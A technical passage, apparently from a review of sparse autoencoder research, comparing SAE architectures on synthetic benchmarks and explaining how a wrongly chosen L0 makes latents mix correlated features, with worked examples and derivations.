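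Gao and colleagues used such curves in 2024 to compare TopK SAEs with ReLU SAEs. TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better at the same L0, and their advantage grew with scale. Researchers still compare SAEs this way. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a change to SAE training, reports explained variance at matched L0s, obtained for ReLU SAEs by training with four different penalties.

Unless SAEs are compared at the same L0, a difference in L0 can look like a difference between architectures. At an L0 of 20, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's JumpReLU SAEs had an explained variance of 0.7906, slightly above the 0.7889 of their BatchTopK SAEs. At an L0 of 25, the BatchTopK SAEs reached 0.7923. Someone who compared JumpReLU at 20 with BatchTopK at 25 would therefore wrongly rank BatchTopK higher.

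### Precision, recall and F1

With synthetic data, a researcher can treat a latent as a detector of a feature and count its mistakes. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is active. Recall is the share of the feature's activations on which the latent fires. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

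F1 is high only if both are high. For example, suppose a feature is active on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and a latent fires more often as L0 rises:

| L0 | Inputs where the latent fires | Correct among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Medium | 150 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| High | 300 | 98 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

Raising L0 from low to medium adds 30 correct activations and 40 false ones, and F1 rises slightly. Raising it from medium to high adds only 8 correct activations but 142 false ones, so F1 falls sharply.

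Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with the feature whose direction is closest to its own, compute the three scores, and average each score over all latents. A latent for a rare feature therefore counts as much as one for a common feature, even though it contributes far less to L0.

### Mean correlation coefficient

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the latents' directions match the features' directions, regardless of when the latents fire. It pairs latents and features one to one, in the way that gives the highest total similarity, and averages over the pairs:

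$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(n, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $n$ is the number of latents, $N$ the number of features, $w_j$ the unit-length decoder direction of latent $j$, and $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$.

Suppose there are two perpendicular features. Latent A has cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.44 with them, and latent B has 0.80 and 0.60. Both latents are closest to the first feature, but MCC pairs each feature with only one latent. The best pairing matches A with the first feature and B with the second, for an MCC of (0.90 + 0.60)/2 = 0.75. F1 has no such restriction, so both latents would count as detectors of the first feature. To catch duplicates, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report uniqueness, the number of different features that are closest to some latent, divided by the number of latents. In this example it is 0.5.

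MCC is an average, so very different SAEs can have the same score. An MCC of 0.76 could mean that every latent has a similarity of 0.76 with its feature, or that 72% of latents match perfectly and the rest are no better than random directions. Random directions would still score about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench because there are so many features to match.

### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. To produce an activation, the generator first selects which features fire. It draws weakly correlated random numbers, one per feature, and a feature fires if its number exceeds its threshold. The thresholds make a few features fire often and most fire rarely, with base rates from 0.4 down to 0.0005.

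The generator then applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which are arranged in 128 trees. A feature can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can fire at a time. This imitates how concepts relate. For example, every poodle is a dog, and no dog is both a poodle and a golden retriever.

Each active feature then gets a strength, on average between 4 and 5. A child feature's strength also depends on its parent's. The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant offset. Activations have an average length of 28, roughly the same as in Pythia-160M, a small language model with the same number of dimensions.

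The true L0 of 34 follows from the features' firing rates. The 4,096 most frequent features account for about 25 of it. The other 12,288 contribute only about 9 in total, so on average each is active on fewer than one input in a thousand. An SAE with 4,096 latents would do well to represent the most frequent features, which makes 25 a more natural target L0 for it than 34.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs of this width on 200 million samples each, at L0s from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per L0. They compared the L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit architectures.

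### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE is a set of nested dictionaries, named after Russian dolls. In this benchmark, the first 128 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, and so do the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. The loss is the sum of the four errors:

$$\sum_{m \in \{128,\,512,\,2048,\,4096\}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. These SAEs use BatchTopK to set L0.

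The nesting encourages the SAE to put common, general features in the early latents. It also discourages a failure called feature absorption. For example, an ordinary SAE can use one fewer active latent on poodles by adding the "dog" direction to its "poodle" latent and leaving the "dog" latent off. If "dog" is among the first 128 latents and "poodle" isn't, doing this makes the smallest dictionary's reconstruction worse.

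The early latents in a Matryoshka SAE can't specialise entirely in helping the full dictionary, so Matryoshka SAEs tend to have worse overall reconstruction than BatchTopK SAEs with the same L0.

### Matching Pursuit SAEs

A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It chooses latents one at a time, starting with the whole activation, $r_0 = x$:

$$j_t = \arg\max_j\; w_j \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (w_{j_t} \cdot r_t)\, w_{j_t}$$

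At each step it picks the latent that best fits the remainder and subtracts that latent's contribution. After $k$ steps, the loss is the squared length of the remainder.

Matching Pursuit can avoid activating redundant latents. If an activation lies along one latent's direction and a second latent points in a similar direction, an ordinary encoder might activate both. Matching Pursuit picks the first and subtracts its contribution, which leaves nothing for the second to reconstruct.

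The same flexibility lets the Matching Pursuit SAE fit accidental overlaps between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the SAEs at an L0 of 25. Fewer dimensions mean more superposition. As superposition increased, explained variance fell for the other four architectures but rose for Matching Pursuit, while Matching Pursuit's MCC and F1 fell.

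A rough calculation shows how this could happen. The dictionary in this example has 4,096 random directions unrelated to the features. If the best direction has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the part of an activation not yet reconstructed, choosing it removes a share $c^2$ of the squared error, and $k$ such choices remove about $1 - (1 - c^2)^k$. In 768 dimensions, $c$ is about 0.13, so 25 choices remove roughly 35% of the error. In 256 dimensions, $c$ is about 0.22, and 25 choices remove roughly 70%. Activations with fewer dimensions are therefore easier to reconstruct from the wrong directions.

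Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this may be why more elaborate encoders have struggled to beat the linear one. A linear encoder is worse at searching for combinations of latents, but that also makes it less able to exploit overlaps unrelated to the features.

### Results on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give exact averages for two of the L0s:

| SAE | F1 at L0 20 | F1 at L0 25 | MCC at L0 20 | MCC at L0 25 | Explained variance at L0 20 | Explained variance at L0 25 |
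|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.746 | 0.793 | 0.770 | 0.779 |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.789 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.753 | 0.791 | 0.795 |
| L1 | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.604 | 0.750 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.827 | 0.835 |

Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but by far the worst F1, so choosing an architecture by explained variance alone would select the one whose latents detect features worst. At an L0 of 25, its uniqueness was 0.83, compared with 0.98 for BatchTopK, which means many of its latents were closest to a feature that another latent already covered. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, though they reconstructed worse than every type except L1.

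Even the best SAEs detected features less accurately than logistic regression probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations. Matryoshka's F1 peaked at about 0.88, while the probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The labels gave the probes an advantage over SAEs, as did a threshold tuned to each feature. But the probes' scores show that the activations contain enough information for a linear encoder to detect these features almost perfectly, despite superposition.

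Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision. The F1 of BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs fell by about 0.09 between L0s of 20 and 25. F1 can fall quickly with a small change in L0 because many latents track rare features. If 5 extra activations per input were spread evenly over 4,096 latents, each latent would fire on an additional 0.12% of inputs. If those extra activations were all false, the precision of a latent that correctly detects a feature active on 0.2% of inputs would fall from 1 to about 0.62.

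Choosing L0 by MCC gives a higher value than choosing it by F1. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) plots both metrics for 35 SAEs trained on this benchmark. F1 fell as L0 rose from 15 to 45 for four of the five architectures, although the averages in the table are nearly flat for Matching Pursuit. For Matryoshka SAEs, F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. MCC rose gently or levelled off for every architecture. A latent that fires too often loses precision, but its MCC does not fall as long as its direction stays the same.

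Even if a trainer knew every feature, the best L0 would depend on which measure they wanted to optimise. With BatchTopK, an L0 of 20 gives much better detectors, while 25 gives slightly better directions and reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the better results of some architectures at 20 to feature absorption. If one latent represents both a parent feature and its child, the SAE needs fewer active latents than there are active features, so its best L0 can be below the true L0 even for the features it covers.

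At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK had a slightly higher MCC than Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think dead latents cause Matryoshka's drop at low L0, rather than a basic weakness in the design. An auxiliary loss designed for the nested dictionaries reduced the number of dead latents and improved the SAEs, mostly at low L0.

### Where L1 SAEs fell behind, and where they led

At both L0s in the table, L1 SAEs had the lowest explained variance and MCC, and only Matching Pursuit had a lower F1. They also did poorly on every measure when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the feature hierarchy deeper. Shrinkage probably explains some of the loss in explained variance, but it can't directly explain the low MCC, because MCC doesn't depend on how strongly latents fire.

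In one experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave every feature the same standard deviation in strength and raised it from 0.5 to 10. At the high end, F1 and explained variance fell for all five architectures, but L1 SAEs had the best MCC, which the researchers cannot explain.

The change in spread also affects sparsity, which makes this result harder to interpret. The generator replaces negative strengths with zero. With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, this happens about 31% of the times a feature would otherwise be active. The true L0 therefore falls as the spread grows, while the SAEs' L0 stays at 25. L1 SAEs may be better at handling either very variable strengths or an L0 that is too high.

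At high L0, JumpReLU did slightly worse than BatchTopK on F1 and MCC, the reverse of the earlier result on Gemma 2 2B. It is unclear whether the difference comes from the data, the training settings or the measures, so the case for separate thresholds is weaker than it would be based on the Gemma results alone.

### High explained variance with few features recovered

The SAEs on SynthSAEBench approximately recover most of their features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found much worse recovery in a setting that looks simpler. They packed 3,200 independent features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and used SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both the width and the L0 matched the data.

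In a version of the data where every feature had the same firing rate, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK, however, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK succeeded even though this limit could not be right for every input, since the number of active features varied with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

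In the other version, firing rates ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered 7–9%, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most frequent.

Counting every feature equally makes this look somewhat worse than it is. With firing rates spread this way, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that recovered only the frequent features could therefore reconstruct much of its input. But someone looking for a rare feature would probably not find it, and couldn't tell from the explained variance that it was missing.

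The small number of dimensions also makes reconstruction a weak test of whether an SAE has found the features. By the same rough calculation as before, 20 greedy choices from 3,200 random directions would explain about 90% of the squared length of an activation in 100 dimensions, so an explained variance of 0.71 is little evidence of success. For SynthSAEBench the calculation gives 35%, so high explained variance is more informative there, though it can still mislead, as it does with Matching Pursuit.

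Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench. Matryoshka came last, well behind TopK, but these results aren't directly comparable with the seemingly contradictory ones above. Korznikov and colleagues measured recovery by averaging each feature's similarity to its nearest latent over all 16,384 features. On that measure, even a dictionary of 4,096 latents that perfectly matched the 4,096 most frequent features would score only about 0.35. TopK scored 0.83 at an L0 of 100, so its SAE almost certainly had more than 4,096 latents. Neither set of results gives a ranking that holds for every width and measure.

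The same paper tests reconstruction on real activations from Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 160, a fully trained JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.85. An SAE whose decoder directions were fixed at random values, with the rest trained, still reached 0.58. Another, whose decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, reached 0.79.

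Korznikov and colleagues take the last figure as evidence that an SAE can reconstruct well without learning meaningful directions. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the limit of 0.8 still lets the decoder directions change considerably. For example, a unit vector made of 0.8 of a random direction and 0.6 of a perpendicular feature has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature, far more than chance would produce in 2,304 dimensions. The partly frozen SAE may therefore have learned a lot about the features. Reconstruction was clearly worse with a fully frozen decoder, which is a cleaner test.

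### What synthetic data can show

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SynthSAEBench is a best case for SAEs because every feature in it is a direction by construction. SAEs still fail to recover these features perfectly, so their architectures and training methods must be responsible for at least some of their poor results on language models, even if those models may not really represent concepts as directions. On this view, the errors on synthetic data are a lower bound on the errors to expect on real models, which present the same difficulties and probably others.

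The first part of this argument is strong, and the probes' F1 of 0.974 supports it. The lower bound is less secure because SynthSAEBench is not easy in every respect. Its features are linear, but by the paper's calculations they overlap more than trillions of random directions would in the larger activation spaces of modern language models. If real models have less overlap, SAEs could make fewer errors of this kind on them.

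Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that correlations between features would only make their own task harder. Yet their features overlap even more than those in SynthSAEBench, with an average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour of about 0.36, compared with 0.15. They also found that TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma 2 2B, where a partly frozen TopK SAE remained competitive with a trained one. They concluded that the advantage was an artefact of the simplified data.

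Some of the synthetic patterns also appear on the language models in *SAEBench*, where Matryoshka SAEs do well on measures of latent quality despite poor reconstruction, and Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on those measures. This agreement makes the synthetic results a more credible guide to broad differences between architectures. It is much weaker evidence about which L0 to use, because the best L0 depends directly on how many features are active.

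Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge they don't know how many features a language model has, how strongly those features are correlated, or how deep their hierarchy goes, so they had to guess these settings for the benchmark. Some concepts may not be linear, and real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to include. The researchers recommend using the benchmark for quick experiments and for diagnosing failures, then testing promising methods on language models.

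Synthetic data can also test the measures that researchers use on language models. Chanin built an ideal SAE from the true directions and activations of the 4,096 most frequent features in SynthSAEBench. On one *SAEBench* measure, which checks whether removing latents also removes a bias from a classifier, this ideal SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Researchers who relied on this measure could choose the wrong L0 or the wrong architecture.

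Chanin also trained small sets of SAEs on altered versions of the benchmark. When he halved the features' firing rates, MCC no longer moved in a single direction as L0 increased. The gentle rise in MCC on the standard benchmark therefore depends partly on that benchmark's firing rates. A trainer can't assume that a higher L0 will improve the latents' directions on other data.

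## Why a wrong L0 makes latents mix features

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 affects what each latent represents, as well as how many latents fire. When an SAE's L0 is below the true L0, latents that combine several features can reconstruct activations better than latents that each match one. Training therefore moves the latents away from the individual features, rather than just leaving some features out of the reconstructions. Two theorems and a series of experiments on synthetic data support the argument, although the experimental results don't quite match the theorems' predictions.

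### Two features and one active latent

The simplest case has two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each with strength 1 when active. On 40% of inputs only $f_1$ is active, on another 40% both are, and on the remaining 20% neither is. The true L0 is therefore 1.2. The SAE has two latents, but only one can fire on any input. It has no biases, and its encoder and decoder use the same directions (tied weights), so an active latent with direction $w$ reconstructs the part of the input that lies along $w$.

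Suppose the latents match the features. Inputs with only $f_1$ cause no error. When both features are active, the SAE can reconstruct only one of them, which leaves a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4.

Now suppose the first latent points along $0.6 f_1 + 0.4 f_2$, while the second stays at $f_2$:

| Active features | Share of inputs | Error with separate latents | Error with a mixed latent |
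|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ only | 0.4 | 0 | 0.308 |
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 0.4 | 1 | 0.077 |
| None | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

Each error is the squared distance from the input to the line through the mixed latent. For $f_1$ alone, it is $0.4^2/(0.6^2 + 0.4^2) = 0.308$. For both features together, it is $(0.6 - 0.4)^2/0.52 = 0.077$. The mixed latent does somewhat worse on the first kind of input and much better on the second. If the second latent stays fixed, the best weights for the first are about 0.618 and 0.382, close to the 0.6 and 0.4 used here, and give an error of 0.153.

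Moving the second latent as well can reduce the error to zero. If the latents point along $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, every input that contains a feature lies along one of them. The proof doesn't cover this solution because it fixes the second latent at $f_2$, where that latent never fires in this example. The theorem's conclusion still holds, because the zero-error solution has a mixed latent. This solution is also a case of feature absorption, since $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$.

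The result doesn't depend on that hierarchy. If the 20% of inputs that are empty contained $f_2$ alone instead, the average error would still be 0.4 with the separate latents and 0.154 with the mixed latent, because the second latent would reconstruct the new inputs perfectly. Latents along $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$ would have an average error of 0.1.

### The general theorem

The second theorem extends the argument to any number of perpendicular features. The SAE has one latent per feature, tied weights, no biases and a TopK activation function. Suppose that on some inputs feature $j$ is active and latent $i$ fires, but latent $j$ is not among the $K$ largest. This must happen for some pair of features if any input has more than $K$ active features.

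The proof starts from a dictionary that matches the features and adds a small amount $\varepsilon$ of feature $j$ to latent $i$:

$$w_i = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}}$$

Let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. Only inputs on which latent $i$ fires are affected, and the squared error along the two features' directions becomes:

| Input | Error at $\varepsilon = 0$ | Error after the change |
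|---|---|---|
| Feature $j$ is active, but latent $j$ doesn't fire | $m_j^2$ | $(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2/(1 + \varepsilon^2)$ |
| Feature $j$ is active, and latent $j$ fires | 0 | $\varepsilon^2(m_i^2 + m_j^2)/(1 + \varepsilon^2)$ |
| Feature $j$ is inactive | 0 | $\varepsilon^2 m_i^2/(1 + \varepsilon^2)$ |

The errors in the last two rows grow with $\varepsilon^2$, so they have no slope at $\varepsilon = 0$. The error in the first row has a slope of $-2 m_i m_j$. If $A$ stands for the inputs in the first row, the slope of the average error is

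$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

This is negative whenever such inputs exist, so a small amount of mixing lowers the error. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and gradient descent would move away from it.

With strengths of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the change lowers the error on the first kind of input by about 0.2. It raises the error by only 0.02 where both latents fire and 0.01 where feature $j$ is inactive. Mixing would therefore reduce the total error even if the SAE left out feature $j$ on only one input for every ten on which feature $i$ occurred without it. In that case the best $\varepsilon$ is about 0.1. It would be smaller, but still above zero, if the SAE left out feature $j$ less often.

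The argument applies to every pair of features that meets the condition, so a low L0 can distort nearly all the latents at once. Frequent features occur together more often, which makes $P(A)$ larger for them and suggests that their latents should be the most distorted.

### Experiments with five and fifty features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first tested the effect on their five-feature model, whose true L0 is 2. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with five latents and gave the first feature a correlation of either 0.4 or −0.4 with each of the others. At an L0 of 2, the SAEs learned the features. At 1.8, the latents for the other four features also contained a component of the first feature, with the same sign as the correlation.

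An L0 of 1.8 means losing only one activation in ten. The mixing worsened as L0 fell further, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features. The researchers also held L0 at 1.8 and varied the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5. Stronger correlations produced more mixing, and a correlation of zero produced none. The pattern was similar, though noisier, when the features overlapped slightly instead of being perpendicular. For that test they had to use an L0 of 1.9, because 1.8 damaged the SAE too much.

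Their larger model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random positive and negative correlations. The most frequent feature has a firing probability of 0.345 and the least frequent 0.05, and active features have strengths close to 1. They report a true L0 of 11, although the firing probabilities they list add up to only about 9.9. BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents gave these results:

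| L0 of the SAE | Learned latents |
|---|---|
| 5 | All affected, with the worst mixing in latents for frequent features |
| 11 | All match the features |
| 18 | Many match the features, while others are mixtures |

Mixed latents could cause problems for steering, which adds a latent's direction to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering with a mixed latent strengthens several features at once, possibly in combinations that never occur in normal use. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a token that would have to represent a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. If the latent includes a negative component of a feature, steering pushes against that feature's direction, and the opposite of a feature may not correspond to any concept. They suspect that mixing helps explain why steering with SAEs has often been disappointing.

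### Why reconstruction curves would reject the correct dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took the correct dictionary for the fifty-feature model and limited it to an average of 5 latents per input. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at an L0 of 5, whose latents all mixed features. A researcher who compared the two by mean squared error at equal L0 would choose the wrong one. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that the architecture with the best reconstruction had some of the worst latents.

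The error of 4.88 is about what a dictionary would produce if its biases did nothing to reduce it. With 11 active features and 5 active latents, the average reconstruction is missing six features. BatchTopK leaves out the weakest features, whose squared strengths average about 0.8, so the expected error is about 4.8. The same calculation with 9.9 active features gives 3.8, which suggests that the true L0 is 11.

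The comparison somewhat favors the trained SAE, because training could fit its biases to an L0 of 5. A decoder bias can supply the average of what the latents leave out. By a rough calculation, the best bias would lower the correct dictionary's error by about 0.8, a little over a third of the gap. The mixed directions probably account for the rest.

The bias matters more at very low L0. A companion post, *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, extends the comparison to an L0 of 1, where the trained SAE still reconstructs better than the correct dictionary, although its latents have almost no relation to the features. But the mean activation, which a bias can supply, accounts for about 2.9 of the average squared length of 11.2, while a single correct latent per input accounts for about 1.6. At this L0, an SAE with a bias could therefore reconstruct better than a correct dictionary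 without biases even if the SAE's latents never fired.

When L0 is too low by just one latent, an SAE that mixes features can have a lower error than one that learned them correctly. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes an earlier model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5, in which one feature is positively correlated with all the others. An SAE trained at an L0 of 5 learned the features, but its error rose to 0.53 when it could use only 4 latents. An SAE trained at an L0 of 4 mixed the correlated feature into all the other latents and had an error of 0.42.

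### Co-occurrence or correlation

The general theorem predicts more mixing than the experiments show. The slope it gives depends only on how often latent $i$ fires while the SAE leaves out feature $j$. Independent features also occur together sometimes, so the theorem predicts that they mix too, and that mixing is always positive. But the five-feature SAEs showed no mixing when the features were uncorrelated, and negative mixing when they were anti-correlated.

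In commenting on the theorem, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that correlation determines the sign of $\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$, so that anti-correlated features mix negatively. This conflicts with their proof, in which the strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$ are both positive on the inputs in $A$. The average of their product is therefore positive, whatever the correlation.

A likelier explanation is that the SAEs in the experiments had biases. Let $z$ be the value of latent $i$, and let $u$ be the part of feature $j$ that is missing from the reconstruction. Without a bias, adding a little of feature $j$ to the latent changes the error at a rate of $-2\,\mathbb{E}[zu]$, which is the theorem's slope in different notation. A decoder bias can already supply the average of $u$. The latent then helps only if it can predict when $u$ is above or below its average, and the slope becomes

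$$-2\big(\mathbb{E}[zu] - \mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[u]\big) = -2\,\text{Cov}(z, u)$$

Suppose that latent $i$ fires on 40% of inputs, that feature $j$ is active but missing from the reconstruction on 10%, and that all values are 1:

| Inputs on which both happen | $\mathbb{E}[zu]$ | $\text{Cov}(z,u)$ | Mixing without a bias | Mixing with a bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.06 | 0.02 | Positive | Positive |
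| 4% | 0.04 | 0 | Positive | None |
| 2% | 0.02 | −0.02 | Positive | Negative |

The two events are independent in the middle row. The last column has the same pattern as the experiments.

Earlier experiments on a related problem support this account. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with too few latents, rather than too few active ones. They call the resulting mixing of correlated features "feature hedging". *Sparse but Wrong* treats the mixing caused by a low L0 as another form of hedging.

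Their smallest SAE had one latent and a decoder bias, and its data contained two perpendicular features. The latent mainly learned $f_1$, which fired on 25% of inputs. If the latent fires with a value of 1 whenever $f_1$ is active, ordinary regression gives the amount of $f_2$ that minimises the error:

$$\text{component of } f_2 = P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)$$

The best bias along $f_2$ is $P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)$. The predictions agree well with what Chanin and colleagues found:

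| Relation between features | $P(f_2 \mid f_1)$ | $P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)$ | Predicted component | Observed component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| $f_2$ occurs only with $f_1$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | About 0.25 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative |

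In the independent case, the decoder bias contained $f_2$ with the predicted magnitude of 0.2. In the hierarchical case, the formula predicts slightly too low a value because it treats the latent's value as fixed. A latent that contains some of $f_2$ also has a higher value when $f_2$ is active, and allowing for this raises the prediction to 0.24.

The L1 penalty explains the exception in the third row. A latent with a positive component of $f_2$ can also fire when $f_2$ occurs alone, which adds to the penalty. A strong enough penalty therefore removes the mixing. This doesn't work if $f_2$ never occurs alone, or if the component is negative and so causes no extra firing. Chanin and colleagues found that a stronger penalty didn't help in either case.

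A theoretical result in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) is consistent with this. The paper analyses an idealised L1 SAE whose latent values don't have to come from an encoder. When this SAE has a bias, its best decoder directions depend on the activations and latent values only after subtracting their means. The directions therefore depend on covariance rather than on how often latents are active together. The derivation is for an L1 penalty, so it doesn't directly cover BatchTopK, but the bias plays the same role in both.

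Dorrell also finds that hierarchical features are especially hard to separate. If "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off and has no latent of its own, the best "dog" latent must include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two are perpendicular. By contrast, a missing feature that varies widely while the existing latents are off can stay out of the dictionary.

Tied weights probably don't explain the difference between theorem and experiment. If only the decoder direction changes and the encoder stays correct, the slope is still $-2 m_i m_j$ on the inputs in $A$. But the activation function could matter. The theorem uses TopK, which lets only a fixed number of latents fire on each input. When latent $i$ fires, latent $j$ is less likely to fire, which can make $z$ and $u$ correlated even if the features are independent. BatchTopK compares values across a whole batch, so one latent's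 firing has almost no effect on whether another fires on the same input.

For the same reason, the true L0 isn't a safe value for TopK under the theorem. If five independent features each fire with probability 0.4, the true L0 is 2, but more than two features are active on 32% of inputs. A TopK SAE with $K = 2$ has to leave something out on those inputs. BatchTopK avoids this by limiting only the average number of active latents per input.

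Retraining the five-feature SAEs without biases would directly test whether the biases are responsible. If they are, independent features should mix positively, as the theorem predicts. Training a TopK version with biases would show how much the activation function contributes.

### When L0 is too high

With an L0 that is too high, the correct dictionary still reconstructs perfectly, so the reconstruction error doesn't push latents away from it. The trouble is that other dictionaries may reconstruct just as well. Take two perpendicular features and two latents with these directions, before scaling to length 1:

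$$w_1 = f_1 - 0.2 f_2, \qquad w_2 = f_2 - 0.2 f_1$$

An input that contains only $f_1$ equals $(w_1 + 0.2\, w_2)/0.96$. The latents can represent $f_2$ and any positive combination of the two features in the same way. A linear encoder can compute the required values, so the error is zero, but both latents have to fire on every input that contains either feature.

Suppose each of the two features occurs alone on 30% of inputs and both occur together on 20%. The true L0 is 1, while the tilted latents need an L0 of 1.6. An SAE limited to an L0 of 1 couldn't use them without leaving out some of their activations. At 1.6, the reconstruction error is the same for the tilted latents, the correct ones, and many others with different tilts. The tilted latents have an L1 about 27% higher on every input, so an L1 penalty would still favour the correct ones, but BatchTopK has no such penalty.

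This accounts for the weaker damage at an L0 of 18. Wrong latents don't give a lower error there than correct ones, so many latents still end up matching features. At an L0 of 5, mixing features does lower the error, and all the latents are affected. The twenty-feature experiments in *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* fit this explanation. With a true L0 of 5, setting L0 to 6 made some latents slightly wrong but didn't systematically mix in the shared feature. Setting it to 8 made most latents badly wrong. An L0 that was too high did the most damage to latents for rare features, while one that was too low did the most damage to latents for frequent features.

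The same post describes a way to combine the strengths of both by training a single SAE on a weighted sum of its reconstruction errors at two L0s, one too low and one too high. The low-L0 error penalises dictionaries that need many active latents, while the high-L0 error penalises mixtures that reconstruct well only with a few. Some mixing remained with one weighting, but the SAE recovered all 20 features with another. Using the method on a language model would still require choosing two L0s and a weighting without knowing the true L0.

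Several dictionaries can also fit equally well for reasons unrelated to L0. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) shows that an SAE can have zero reconstruction error without matching any of the features. The analysis assumes features are so sparse that they almost always occur alone, so it doesn't describe the effect of leaving out features that occur together.

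Setting L0 correctly does not guarantee that an SAE recovers the true features. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, L0 and width both matched the data, yet BatchTopK recovered only 3 of 3,200 equally frequent features. The features fired independently, so correlation can't explain the failure. A more plausible cause is that the features' directions overlap heavily, which allows many wrong dictionaries to reconstruct the data fairly well. The perfect recovery at an L0 of 11 shows that the right L0 can be enough in an easy case.

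### Approaching the true L0 from above and below

The L0 at the start of training also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the fifty-feature model, starting some with an L0 above 11 and others below it. They moved L0 linearly to 11 over the first 25,000 steps and then held it there. The SAEs that started too high recovered the features, but those that started too low did not, even though they also finished at the correct L0.

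When L0 falls towards its true value, wrong dictionaries that need extra active latents begin to reconstruct worse than the correct one. Reducing the error then moves the latents towards the features. If L0 starts too low, the latents have already become mixtures by the time it rises to 11. The correct dictionary would have a lower error, but the latents may have to change together to reach it, and small changes to each may not help.

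Tang and colleagues give a simple example of such a trap. Two perpendicular features almost never occur together, and the SAE has two latents. One latent responds to both features and reconstructs their average, while the other is dead. This leaves half of each feature's squared length unexplained, whereas a correct dictionary would leave none. Training stops there because the gradient is zero for both the encoder and the decoder. The example depends on a dead latent, which may not be what held back the SAEs in the fifty-feature experiment, but it shows how an SAE can fail to correct a mixed latent even when it has enough capacity to do so.

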